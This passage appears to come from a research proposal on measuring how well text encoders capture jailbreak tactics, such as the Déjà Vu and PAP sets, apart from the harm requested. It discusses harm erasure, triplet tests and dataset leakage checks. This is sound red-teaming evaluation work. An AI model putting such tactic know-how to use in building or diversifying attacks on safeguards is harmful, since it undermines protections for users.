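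In the crossed experiment with the Déjà Vu tactics and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the first is at most about 0.068, the second is between 0.302 and 0.370, and the third is 19 percent. The third reaches 29 percent for the PAP tactics with text-embedding-3-large.

The second quantity isn't enough on its own, because an encoder like Qiu and Li's might bring it close to zero by placing all harmful prompts together. The encoder would then fail on the first quantity.

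The third quantity gives the clearest comparison between a tactic-aware encoder and harm erasure. Harm erasure can't raise this share if the effects of harm and tactic are additive and the embeddings keep similar lengths. A tactic-aware encoder could raise it by ignoring wording, which would be the main reason to prefer the encoder over harm erasure.

The comparison should still be fair to erasure. A tester normally knows which harm each attack was meant to request and can therefore fit an eraser to the new prompts. Tactic labels for new attacks usually don't exist, so a trained encoder has to work without them. Reporting erasure fitted to the training prompts and, separately, to the new ones would show how much of any advantage comes from the extra information. The comparison should also include the unchanged encoder, the same encoder with an instruction, and embedded descriptions.

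Triplets like those of Blair and colleagues would make the test harder. The positive would apply the anchor's tactic to a different harm, using very different words, and the negative would apply a different tactic to the same harm while keeping as much of the anchor's wording as possible. Random guessing would get about half of the triplets right, and an encoder that groups prompts by harm and wording should do much worse.

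The training and test prompts should come from different language models, so that an encoder can't score well by recognizing one model's writing patterns. People should check a sample to confirm that each prompt uses its assigned tactic. Researchers should also look for prompts that appear in both the training and test sets, since Qiu and Li found that two of their four benchmarks shared some prompt texts.

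Passing this test would show that the encoder represents tactics in prompts written for the test. But real attackers mix several tactics in one prompt and choose them to suit the harm. The last step would therefore be to have people label the tactics in a few hundred real attacks, then compare the number of distinct tactics they find with the encoder's diversity scores. These attacks should not come from attackers trained on distances from the same encoder.
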